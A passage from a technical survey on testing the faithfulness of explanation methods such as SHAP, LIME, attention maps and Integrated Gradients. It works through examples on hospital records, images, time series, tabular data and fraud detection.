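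This problem gets worse as an analyst tries more explainers. Suppose a network has a serious fault, and each explainer has a 50% chance of producing a chart that looks sensible anyway. An analyst who runs one explainer misses the fault half the time. If the explainers err independently, an analyst who runs two and keeps the better-looking chart misses it 75% of the time, and one who does the same with six misses it 98% of the time. Analysts can avoid this by choosing the explainer, its settings and the measure of agreement before looking at any charts, and by reporting every explainer they ran, including those whose charts looked wrong.

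## Testing which explanation follows the model

An analyst can choose between explanations by testing them on the network rather than by how sensible they look. The usual test removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. If the network depended on those features, the fall should be large.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a random ranking

The two most common measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models in which people marked the passages that justify each answer. If $R$ is the set of top-ranked features in an input $x$, then

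$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

Here $f(x \setminus R)$ is the output without those features, and $f(R)$ is the output when only they remain. Comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small.

Suppose a network puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 0.90. The predicted risk falls to 0.30 without the three top-ranked measurements, and to 0.85 with only those three. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The prediction depended heavily on these three measurements, which were almost enough to produce it by themselves.

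The test needs a control, because removing any three measurements might change the network's output. The analyst therefore repeats the test many times with random rankings. If removing three random measurements lowers the risk to 0.80 on average, the random rankings score 0.10 against the explanation's 0.60, so the explanation has identified measurements that matter to the network. If random removal lowers the risk to 0.35, the random rankings score 0.55, and most of the fall has little to do with which measurements are removed.

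A fair comparison also removes the same amount of data for each explanation. An explanation that listed all 40 measurements would have a perfect sufficiency of zero. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) averages over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens instead of relying on one cut-off. In the sepsis network CNN-ViT, attention applies to blocks of time, while SHAP can score measurements. Removing three of twelve blocks deletes 25% of the record, but removing three of 40 measurements deletes only 7.5%, so attention could score better simply because more data was removed.

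The sign of the scores matters too. In the earlier three-token example with deleted tokens, SHAP's largest score by size was −1.83, for token 3. Removing that token raises the output from 0.20 to 0.67, so comprehensiveness is −0.47 even though the Shapley value is correct. For this test, the analyst should rank features by signed score, so that those that raised the output come first.

Even then, the two measures can disagree. Take a network whose output is 0.10 with no features present. It rises by 0.70 if lactate or blood pressure is present (either is enough), and by another 0.10 if heart rate is present. With all three, the output is 0.90. Two explanations each name one feature:

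| Feature named | Output without it | Output with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Heart rate | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Heart rate ranks higher on comprehensiveness because blood pressure fully replaces the missing lactate, but lactate ranks higher on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines reversals of this kind between comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation's scores predict changes in the output. An analyst who reports only one measure may be reporting the one that favours their preferred explainer.

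### Faithfulness on hospital records

Fan and colleagues applied both measures to their three MIMIC-IV networks. Each network had three tasks, making nine pairs of model and task, six of them with an attention network. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and combined the measures into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The sepsis example would score 0.57. The table shows the number of pairs in which the method on the left scored higher than SHAP, LIME or a random ranking.

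| Method | Beat KernelSHAP | Beat LIME | Beat random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | – | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 2 of 9 | – | 6 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention did best, and beat Integrated Gradients in four of six pairs. It did worse than SHAP and LIME only for the Transformer on length of stay, a model that had probably trained poorly. SHAP beat the random ranking every time, but LIME did worse than random in three of nine pairs.

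Fan and colleagues did not test raw attention, so their result does not support the plain attention maps in many side-by-side hybrids. Other evidence suggests that the gradients matter. In Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's masking tests on text, a gradient-weighted method outscored KernelSHAP, but raw attention scored lower than both KernelSHAP and LIME. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* likewise describes LIME and KernelSHAP as more comprehensive than attention-based methods, citing the ERASER benchmark.

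LIME's poor result may be largely due to its settings. Fan and colleagues used only 200 perturbed samples per case, while Aamir and colleagues used 5,000. With 25 times fewer samples, the random error is about five times as large. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a better result for LIME on models that make decisions from text. In its comparison across models, which used 512 altered versions of each input, LIME and KernelSHAP consistently beat random rankings on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They also beat the simpler method of deleting one feature at a time. The data and models differ too, so the number of samples is only one possible reason for LIME's better result.

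DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking in three pairs, all with attention networks. Fan and colleagues suspect that its layer-by-layer calculation conflicts with the way attention redistributes weight after a change. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, so anyone who uses it to explain an attention network should compare it with a random ranking first.

Gradient-weighted attention's wins could be due to chance, since a given one of two equally good methods would win at least five times out of six about 11% of the time. The table also does not show how large the wins were. The test may favor gradient-weighted attention, which sets negative gradients to zero and so ranks first only features that seem to raise the output. Fan and colleagues do not say whether they ranked SHAP scores by signed value or by absolute value. If they used absolute value, some of the top-ranked features would have lowered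 SHAP's comprehensiveness, like token 3.

The ketoacidosis results provide little evidence about patients with the condition, because a random 1,000 samples from the test set would contain only about three true cases, by the earlier estimate. A doctor would mostly want an explanation for an alarm, so a better test would draw equal numbers of alarms and non-alarms and report them separately.

The combined score also has a fault. In the example with lactate and heart rate, it ranks heart rate (0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03) above lactate (0 × 0.90 = 0), even though lactate alone brings the output almost to its full value. Hospital records contain many measurements that can stand in for each other, so this fault could affect real comparisons.

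### Running time

Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality cases would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which suggests about 41 hours. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, so it would take roughly three hours.

They overstate the problem in calling SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for this kind of work. Three hundred hours is twelve and a half days on their equipment, and an analyst can split the cases between several machines. For a single patient, SHAP takes about eight seconds and LIME under two, which is fast enough for a bedside alert. The running time matters more for an audit of every past prediction, or for repeated runs to check how stable the scores are, since ten SHAP runs per patient would take 3,000 hours.

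LIME's 64-hour running time also depends on using 200 samples. If the time grows in proportion, 5,000 samples would take about 1,600 hours. A developer can therefore make LIME look fast or precise by changing the number of samples, so they should report the running time and the faithfulness score from the same run.

### Tests with a known answer

Another way to test explanations is to create data in which only certain inputs carry information. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* describes a test with artificial spectra, each with some noise and three separate peaks of random height, position and width. A Transformer with one attention layer learned to predict the height of the first peak. Its typical error was about 4% of the average height, so it must have used the region around that peak.

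The test used 500 new spectra. For attention, the importance of each point was the average weight it received from all points, and for SHAP it was the absolute score. The researchers then fitted a bell-shaped curve to each set of scores and compared it with the real peak:

| | Attention | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the peak's position | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Correlation with the true position | 0.97 | 0.45 |
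| Follows the peak's height | no | yes |
| Follows the peak's width | no | no |

Attention located the peak more precisely, but only SHAP tracked its height, as their definitions suggest. SHAP compares a spectrum with an average one, so a peak far from average height gets large scores, while attention weights sum to one regardless of the peak's height.

The same comparison may explain part of SHAP's error in position. If the peak is to the left of its usual place, SHAP can give one score to the signal on the left and another to the missing signal in the usual place. A single curve fitted to both would miss the true position. The paper attributes the difference to SHAP's lower precision without testing this possibility, so the figures may understate how well SHAP located the peak.

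Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024), in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, tested attention on tabular data. Their network, sTabNet, has a simple attention layer that gives each feature a weight. They simulated 1,000 examples in six classes, with 10 informative features and 90 noise features, and varied how hard the classes were to tell apart. As the task became harder, sTabNet's attention weights still separated the informative features from the noise, but the SHAP scores did so less and less.

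Their experiment does not support that conclusion, because they ran SHAP on XGBoost and not on sTabNet. On the hardest task, XGBoost was close to guessing. An accurate explanation of a guessing model should not single out the informative features, since the model has not learned to use them. Raieli and colleagues acknowledge that the SHAP scores reflect how well XGBoost predicts. A fair test would run SHAP on sTabNet and compare its feature ranking with the one from sTabNet's attention. The experiment suggests that sTabNet is better than XGBoost at finding informative features in this kind of data.

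They also removed the features with the most attention and retrained the network, and accuracy dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the features carried information about the classes, but weaker evidence about what the original network used, because each retrained network is a new model.

The tabular foundation model TabPFN is a harder test because it has twelve layers. It attends to columns as well as labelled examples, so an analyst can rank the columns by the attention they receive. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave TabPFN simulated data with two informative columns and added random columns until there were 512 in total. The two informative columns ranked highest throughout, and ROC-AUC remained high.

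Adding columns derived from the informative pair made the ranking less reliable. With up to 128 of these correlated columns, predictions were as good as before, but the informative columns sometimes dropped out of the top two. With eight correlated columns, one informative column also fell out of SHAP's top two. Hu and Ghelichi warn that the true explanatory variables can become difficult to identify. However, neither explanation is necessarily wrong about the model. If TabPFN uses a derived column in place of the original, a faithful explanation should rank the derived column highly.

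The choice of layer also affected the result. In a smaller version with eight columns, attention in layer 3 went mostly to the label, and in the middle layers it spread over the columns before settling on the informative pair. An analyst who extracted only layer 3 would have missed that pair. Hu and Ghelichi also averaged attention over all rows, so their result applies to the dataset as a whole, not to the explanation for an individual patient.

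In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) adapted the model to data with far more columns than rows. They simulated tables with 50 rows and 200 to 5,000 columns, of which three, five or seven were informative. Average attention recovered the informative columns about as well as a random forest's importance scores did. A good result is hard to get by luck, because if five of 5,000 columns are informative, five columns picked at random would include one of them only about once in 200 tries.

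However, these tables had no redundant columns, while real gene data has many. On real cancer data, nine of the ten genes that received the most attention for breast cancer had a known direct link to the disease, but only one of ten did for a type of brain tumour. Such links make a ranking plausible but do not show whether the model used those genes. Kolberg and colleagues advise caution with realistic biomedical data.

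The results for time series are less encouraging. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, created 70 simulated datasets, most with 50 variables over 50 time steps. They tested ten explainers, including GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP but not LIME or attention weights, on recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks. Many explainers found the right time steps but marked almost every variable at those steps as important. Some did little better than a random ranking. If a sepsis alert came with such an explanation, a nurse could see when something changed but not which measurement had changed.

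Ismail and colleagues improved the charts by splitting the task in two. They first hid each time step and measured how much the explanation changed. Then they did the same for each variable within the steps that mattered, and multiplied the two results. In a newer test, Fan and colleagues showed that KernelSHAP can consistently beat a random ranking on hospital records. But they did not know the right answer, so they could not check for the fault that Ismail and colleagues found.

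Attention does well mainly when the network has few layers, one region or a few separate columns carry the information, and the user does not need to know whether those inputs raised or lowered the output, or by how much. With few layers, the weights still apply to recognisable inputs. The spectra met all three conditions. An intensive care record meets few of them, since many related measurements carry information and a nurse needs to know which of them raised the risk. TabPFN shows that a deep network can also give useful attention rankings, at least when they are averaged over a whole dataset.

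### Nine explainers on breast ultrasound

Images allow a further kind of test, because experts can outline the region that matters. Thanusanth, Thuseethan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-aware Robustness Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, compared nine explainers on nine networks that classify breast ultrasound images. They used three measures:

- Pointing is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the lesion.
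- Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the lesion, divided by the total area the two cover.
- Coverage is the share of the lesion that the explanation highlights.

SHAP had the highest overlap in eight of the nine networks. It had or shared the highest pointing score in only three, and the highest coverage in four. Thanusanth and colleagues conclude that no explainer is best for every network and measure. The averages for SHAP and LIME are:

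| Type of network | SHAP pointing | LIME pointing | SHAP overlap | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deep | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Lightweight | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Transformer | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

SHAP did much better than LIME everywhere, although even SHAP's best overlap was only 0.24. LIME's pointing score may be low partly because LIME usually gives a whole patch of the image the same score, so the "highest" pixel can be an arbitrary point in that patch. LIME's overlap was also low, which suggests that the pointing measure is not the only problem.

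Thanusanth and colleagues also conclude that hybrid networks, which combine convolution with attention or with ideas from Transformers, give the most consistent explanations. The table does not support this for SHAP, where lightweight networks did at least as well. The pointing scores are all multiples of 1/68, so the explanation test apparently used 68 images. With that many images, a score of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.06, so many of the differences between networks could be due to chance.

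The study has no random control, so readers cannot tell whether a pointing score of 0.10 is better than picking a pixel at random. The answer depends on how much of the image the lesions fill. The study also did not test attention maps, even though several of the networks use attention, so it does not show whether attention or SHAP explains those networks better.

Agreement with a lesion outline measures plausibility, although Thanusanth and colleagues write that it reflects faithfulness. A network may rely on a shadow beside the lesion or on a marking left by the scanner, and a faithful explanation would then highlight that feature and score badly. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to such tests because the standard stays the same whichever model the analyst is explaining. The analyst could test faithfulness on these images by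 covering the highlighted region and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

### Problems with deletion tests

Like SHAP and LIME, deletion tests run the network on inputs that differ from its training data, so the output may fall because the input is unfamiliar and not because the missing part was important. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises attempts to solve this. One method, ROAR, retrains the network on the altered data so that missing features are no longer unfamiliar. Another, ROAD, replaces the missing part with estimated values. Its developers had found that the shape of a deleted region can reveal the class, much as a lesion-shaped hole still shows where the lesion was.

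Retraining takes computing time and can also mislead. Suppose a network relies on lactate, and blood pressure carries much the same information. After the analyst removes lactate and retrains, the new network uses blood pressure and predicts almost as well. Lactate would then appear unimportant, although the original network depended on it. Retraining measures whether the remaining features can make up for the one removed, so it suits a scientist studying sepsis better than a hospital checking its alarm.

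The value that replaces the deleted parts can also change which explainer scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six explainers changed with this value. If an analyst replaces sepsis measurements with zero, the average in scaled data, an explainer that uses zero as its reference input has an advantage over one that uses other patients' data. Repeating the test with two or three replacement values would show whether the same explainer scores best each time.

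Some tests cannot distinguish between explanations. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the score for XGBoost was 0.62 whether the test removed SHAP's top 3 features or its top 82, and LIME's scores were almost identical. The top three features may have accounted for the whole effect, or removing any three might have produced the same score. Comparing these results with those for a random ranking would have shown which was true.

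Rawal and colleagues formalise a deeper objection to the many tests that alter an input and check how well the scores account for the change in output. LIME and SHAP choose their scores by fitting a linear model to altered inputs, so they come close to optimising the test itself. LIME's scores do best when the test adds random noise to the input and uses squared error, and SHAP's do best when it replaces features with their averages, with suitable weights. A good test result may then mean only that the explainer and the test alter the data in the same way.

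This bias makes Fan and colleagues' main result more convincing. Gradient-weighted attention does not delete inputs, but it beat two explainers that do, even though the test should have favoured them. The bias is a stronger objection to studies in which SHAP or LIME beats attention on a deletion test, including the comparisons on text.

Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that uses only real data. To test an explanation of the model's prediction for a patient, AXE finds the cases most similar to that patient on the features the explanation ranks highest, then checks whether the model made the same prediction for them. The score is the share of those cases with the same prediction, so with five neighbours, 0.6 means that three matched. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4.

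AXE avoids strange inputs but, like conditional SHAP, it can give a high score to an explanation that names a feature the model never used. If a model uses waist circumference, an explanation that names body mass index would still score well, because people with a similar index mostly get the same prediction. AXE therefore tests which features help people predict the model's output, while deletion comes closer to testing what the model computes.

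Mumuni and Mumuni cite Fake-CAM, an obviously wrong way of highlighting images that outperformed leading methods on existing measures of explanation quality. They also describe a simple check that randomises the network's parameters or its training data to see whether the explanation changes. Many gradient-based image maps hardly changed. If an explanation stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it cannot be describing what the network learned. The check is quick, but passing it proves only that the explanation depends on the network in some way.

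Simulated data avoids several of these problems, but it may be too simple to predict how an explainer will behave on a ward. Independent columns and well-separated peaks lack the overlap among lactate, blood pressure and heart rate, and TabPFN's rankings became less reliable once the columns were correlated. The known answer also describes which features are informative in the data, and a network may need only six of ten such features. Ismail and colleagues found that in most cases the explainers whose top features caused the steepest drop in accuracy were the worst at identifying the informative ones. An analyst can get more realistic test data by planting a known signal in real patient records. For example, the analyst could raise the recorded temperature in half of the records and train the network to detect the change. If no other measurement carries that signal, the network must use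 temperature, and any explainer that ranks it low has failed.

These tests all assume that nobody has manipulated the model or the explanation, but researchers have deliberately made attention, SHAP and LIME explanations misleading. An outside auditor therefore needs access to the model as well as the explanation charts.

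## Joining the explainer to the model

Some developers compute Shapley values from attention weights, train networks that can produce Shapley values with little computation, or use attribution scores to train and combine models, rather than only showing two charts side by side.

### Attention inside the Shapley calculation

Eggen and colleagues replace the many model runs in a Shapley calculation with a single matrix of gradient-weighted attention:

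$$M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} A^{(l,h)} \odot \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads and $y$ the output for the class being explained. The entry $M_{ij}$ estimates how much the attention from element $i$ to element $j$ supports that output. This estimate assumes the output changes roughly in proportion to the attention weights and words affect the prediction mainly through attention.

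Eggen and colleagues propose three ways to value a set $S$ of words:

- **Classification token:** add up $M_{cj}$ for every word $j$ in $S$, where $c$ is the classification token.
- **Pairs:** add up $M_{ij} + M_{ji}$ for every pair of words in $S$.
- **Maximum:** add up the larger of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ for every pair.

In the classification-token version, the Shapley formula returns the original entries unchanged, because each word adds its own entry to every set it joins and the formula's weights sum to one. Eggen and colleagues call the result a scaled version of the original entries, but the scaling factor is 1.

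For the pair version, they derive a formula that avoids going through all the subsets. It simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}(M_{ij} + M_{ji}) + \frac{1}{N}\left(M_{ii} - \text{mean}_{j \neq i}\, M_{jj}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of words. Each pair's value is split equally between its two words, and the last term is a small correction because a word on its own has the value $M_{ii}$. If the three pairs in a three-word sentence have values of 0.4 (words 1 and 2), 0.2 (words 1 and 3) and 0.1 (words 2 and 3), and the words have equal values on their own, the scores are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15.

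The same formula works for the maximum version, with the maximum in place of the sum, because the maximum compares two fixed entries of the matrix and so gives each pair a fixed value whatever other words are present. Eggen and colleagues state that no such shortcut exists for this version, so they estimated it from 100 sampled subsets on longer texts. The sampling was unnecessary and also harmed the results. On IMDb film reviews, they kept only the top 20% of words and compared the new predictions with the original ones. The F1 score was 0.569 with randomly sampled subsets, no better than the 0.570 for a random ranking of the words.

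They tested all the versions on BERT models, replacing removed words with a mask token. The table gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better, followed by sufficiency, where lower is better:

| Method | SST-2 film reviews | IMDb film reviews | AG News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| Raw attention, classification token | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
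| Grad-SAM | 0.152 / 0.191 | 0.115 / 0.229 | 0.086 / 0.201 |
| Gradient-weighted, pairs | 0.166 / 0.178 | 0.125 / 0.213 | 0.102 / 0.187 |
| Gradient-weighted, classification token | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

Gradient-weighted attention from the classification token came close to SHAP. The two were equal within the margin of error on SST-2. On IMDb, the attention method had better comprehensiveness and SHAP had better sufficiency. On AG News, SHAP was better on both measures. The attention method needs only one forward pass to get the weights and one backward pass to get the gradients. Raw attention from the same token did clearly worse, which fits other evidence that the gradients matter.

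The Shapley formula did not contribute to this success, since it returns the classification-token entries unchanged. The pair version, in which the formula did have an effect, scored lower, and so did Grad-SAM, which adds up what each word receives from all the others. The advantage therefore seems to come from using only the classification token's row of the matrix.

The comparison may also be unfair to SHAP, because Eggen and colleagues ranked words by the size of their scores and ignored the sign. This lowers SHAP's comprehensiveness when some of the scores largest in size are negative, as with token 3, but it doesn't affect the ranking by classification-token scores, which are never negative. SHAP might have come out ahead if its words had been ranked by signed score.

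### Networks that can run on part of the input

The attention matrix is only a substitute for the network. Another way to save time is to keep the network's own output as the payoff but build a network that can handle missing features directly. Transformers suit this because attention masking can remove an element completely. Before the softmax, the program sets the element's attention score to minus infinity or a very large negative number. Its weight becomes zero, and the softmax redistributes its attention among the remaining elements, as it did for deleted tokens in the three-token example. The program has to mask the element in every layer, or information from it could come back through vectors that already contain some of it.

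Masking doesn't require a reference value, but a network trained only on complete inputs may perform poorly when parts are missing. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, tested this on networks that divide an image into 196 patches. Most ways of removing patches worked well when less than a quarter were missing. Beyond that, networks without special training gave predictions increasingly different from those for the full image.

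Their method, ViT Shapley, has three steps:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with random patches masked. The copy learns to match the original classifier's prediction for the complete image.
2. They train a second network, the explainer, to give a score $\phi_i$ to every patch. For random subsets $S$, it learns to minimise $\bigl(g(S) - g(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\bigr)^2$, where $g$ is the output of the fine-tuned copy.
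3. To explain a new image, they run the explainer once.

The second step uses the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, but the explainer learns to solve it for all images instead of starting again for each one. Training does not require knowing the correct Shapley values. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model evaluations per image to match the explainer's accuracy. They also proved that the explainer's error falls to zero as its loss approaches the minimum, which is the loss of the exact Shapley values. That minimum is unknown in practice, so the developer cannot determine the size of the error from the training loss.

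To test the explanations, they deleted patches from highest to lowest rank and averaged the probability of the correct class across the deletions. A lower average means the ranking placed the important patches nearer the top.

| Ranking | Photographs | Bone and joint X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.951 | 0.847 |
| Attention rollout | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.793 | 0.592 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 |

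ViT Shapley clearly performed best, but this test used the same fine-tuned copy and the same masking that the explainer had learned from. Rawal and colleagues warn that such a match favours the explainer. ViT Shapley also did best when a separately trained network made the predictions. When Covert and colleagues retrained the classifier on the masked images, however, several other methods found important patches sooner. They suspected that the positions of the deleted patches revealed the class. After they retrained without position codes, deleting the first few patches chosen by ViT Shapley again reduced accuracy fastest.

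A hospital could keep its original classifier for predictions, so accuracy would not change. But the scores describe the fine-tuned copy, so the developer would have to check that the two models agree on complete images.

Other researchers have built Shapley values into networks in different ways. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) makes them part of the network's layers. Its shallow networks produce exact Shapley values, but its deep ones keep only some properties of Shapley values, such as scores that add up to the output. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) describes a small side network that learns to explain a frozen Transformer. The side network can use vectors of 96 numbers when the Transformer uses vectors of 768. Training takes fewer computing resources because gradients do not have to pass back through the large network.

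### An electricity forecaster that explains itself

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, use masking in the forecasting network itself, so the same model makes and explains the predictions. Their network, SHAPformer, predicts hourly electricity demand for the next week from the past week's demand, the calendar and the weather. They divide the inputs into 13 groups, one for each of the seven past days of demand and one for each of six other variables, such as temperature and holidays. Each group has a 50% chance of being masked in each training example.

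To explain a forecast, the method runs the network on all 8,192 subsets of the groups. It then uses a variant of the Shapley formula that scores past demand as a whole before dividing that score among the seven days. The method needs neither sampled subsets nor background data.

| Model and explainer | Forecast error (megawatts) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, SHAP on 2,184 separate values | 263.1 | 484 |
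| Transformer, SHAP on 13 groups | 263.1 | 3.5 |
| SHAPformer | 265.9 | 0.6 |

SHAPformer's forecast error was about 1% higher than the plain Transformer's, much less than the variation between training runs, so the two models were about equally accurate in this comparison. XGBoost had an error of 387, but Hertel and colleagues ran it with default settings, so it was not a strong baseline. Training SHAPformer took about 13 times as long as training the plain Transformer.

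Most of the 800-fold gain in speed came from grouping the features, which alone made explanations 137 times faster. Masking made them only about six times faster again. On a synthetic dataset, with a larger network and 14 groups, SHAPformer took 22 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for SHAP applied to the plain Transformer with grouped features. However, SHAPformer used every subset, while SHAP sampled ten orderings.

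Each extra group doubles the number of subsets. If trained this way, a sepsis network like CNN-ViT could score its twelve time blocks exactly, but its 40 measurements would still need grouping or sampling.

Hertel and colleagues also calculated correct scores from the rule that generated the synthetic data, and compared the explanations with them. SHAPformer's average scores were close to the correct ones, except that it underestimated the importance of the month. The plain Transformer's scores were further off, but they may still have been faithful to that network, because the correct scores describe the data and not what either network learned.

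Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. This is partly right, because masked training teaches the network to predict as well as it can from whatever features are available. Its outputs for incomplete inputs therefore estimate the values that conditional SHAP needs. But SHAPformer's scores, like other conditional scores, can credit a feature that the network hardly uses when the input is complete.

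Masked training may also change what the network relies on. On real demand data, SHAPformer's explanations ranked past demand first, while those for the plain Transformer emphasised the hour and the day of the week. The network and the explainer both differed, so either could be responsible. Running the same sampling-based explainer on both networks would help separate their effects.

### Using attribution scores in training

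SHAPformer's training hides features but never looks at their scores. In explanation-guided training, the scores themselves enter the loss. Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, tests this on LightGBM with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stability}}$$

The first term measures prediction error, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. The entropy penalty is low when a few features have most of the SHAP importance. Four features with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59. The stability penalty grows with the differences between SHAP scores in different cases. These are averages over five classification datasets:

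| Measure | LightGBM | With SHAP penalties |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 1.83 | 1.65 |
| Importance held by the top features | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.865 | 0.860 |

Accuracy did not fall, but the gains are small and are reported without confidence intervals. On five regression datasets, the average error fell from 11.78 to 11.45. This average mixes house prices, sound levels and a measure of diabetes progression, so the dataset with the largest numbers dominates it. Saadallah also doesn't explain how the penalties change the trees that LightGBM grows, which makes it hard to tell what caused the differences.

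With the entropy penalty, the explanations became more concentrated, as intended, but not more stable. Concentrated scores make a shorter chart, but not necessarily a more faithful one. If six measurements contributed to a sepsis alert, a faithful chart should show all six.

A more serious fault is that the stability penalty compares every pair of cases, however different they are. Taken to its limit, it would reward a model whose explanation was the same for every patient. Saadallah describes the penalty as making explanations consistent for similar cases, and a version that compared only similar patients would fit that aim better.

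*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a method for training a network to focus on particular words when recognising what a customer wants from a short message. LIME and SHAP tend to highlight words that similar requests share, such as "alarm", which appears both when people set an alarm and when they ask about one. Training a network to focus on that word could make it confuse the two requests more often.

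The method combines word scores from three sources:

- LIME, applied to the language model Llama-3-8B.
- A new procedure that also gives Llama the list of possible requests, then masks words to see which ones separate the correct request from similar ones.
- Integrated Gradients, applied to a small language model, RoBERTa, that has already learned the task.

After merging these scores into a target $a^p$, the researchers train a new RoBERTa model with the loss

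$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\lVert a^p - a^s \rVert^2$$

where $a^s$ holds the new model's own Integrated Gradients scores and $\beta$ sets how much they count. The table shows the results on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 classes. Here the researchers divide comprehensiveness and sufficiency by the original probability and report them as percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered questions | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
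|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 70.3% | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| LIME scores only | 92.8% | 75.9% | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| All three sources | 93.5% | 85.0% | 68.2 | 24.0 |

Ordinary accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points, or about 27 of the 3,080 test questions. The gains were larger with only five training examples per class, where accuracy rose from 75.6% to 79.1% on HWU64, a set of everyday requests, and from 74.0% to 78.6% on Banking77. Integrated Gradients alone reached 79.1% on Banking77, so combining all the sources was not always best.

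The 15-point gain on altered questions is less convincing than it looks. The researchers altered the questions by adding or swapping keywords chosen with the new Llama procedure, and the combined method had trained on scores from the same procedure. Independently chosen changes would test robustness more fairly.

The better comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores also need careful reading, because they compare two different networks. They suggest that the new network depends more on a few words and works better with only those words. That could make it easier to explain, but it does not show that Integrated Gradients describes the new network more accurately than the old one. To test that, the researchers would have to compare Integrated Gradients with other explainers on the same network.

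### Weighting two fraud detectors by their agreement

Attribution scores can also set the weight of each model in an ensemble. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) tested this on 590,540 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The system, SGAE, combines XGBoost with an LSTM that reads a card's earlier transactions. The study therefore tests SHAP-guided weighting in general, not attention.

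For each transaction, SGAE computes SHAP scores for both models and compares how they rank the same five features. If $A$ is the rank correlation, the weight on the LSTM's prediction is

$$w = \begin{cases} 0.1 \tanh(A/0.297) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ 0.4 & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

The LSTM gets at most 0.1 of the weight when the explanations agree and 0.4 when they disagree, which happened for 8.7% of the validation transactions. XGBoost gets the rest. Uddin chose these weights using validation data.

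Under this rule, the LSTM's weight jumps at $A = 0$. With five features, swapping two adjacent features in one ranking can change $A$ from 0 to −0.1, which raises the weight from 0 to 0.4. If the LSTM gives a fraud probability of 0.90 and XGBoost gives 0.30, the combined probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54. A small sampling error in the LSTM's SHAP scores could therefore determine whether the bank blocks a payment.

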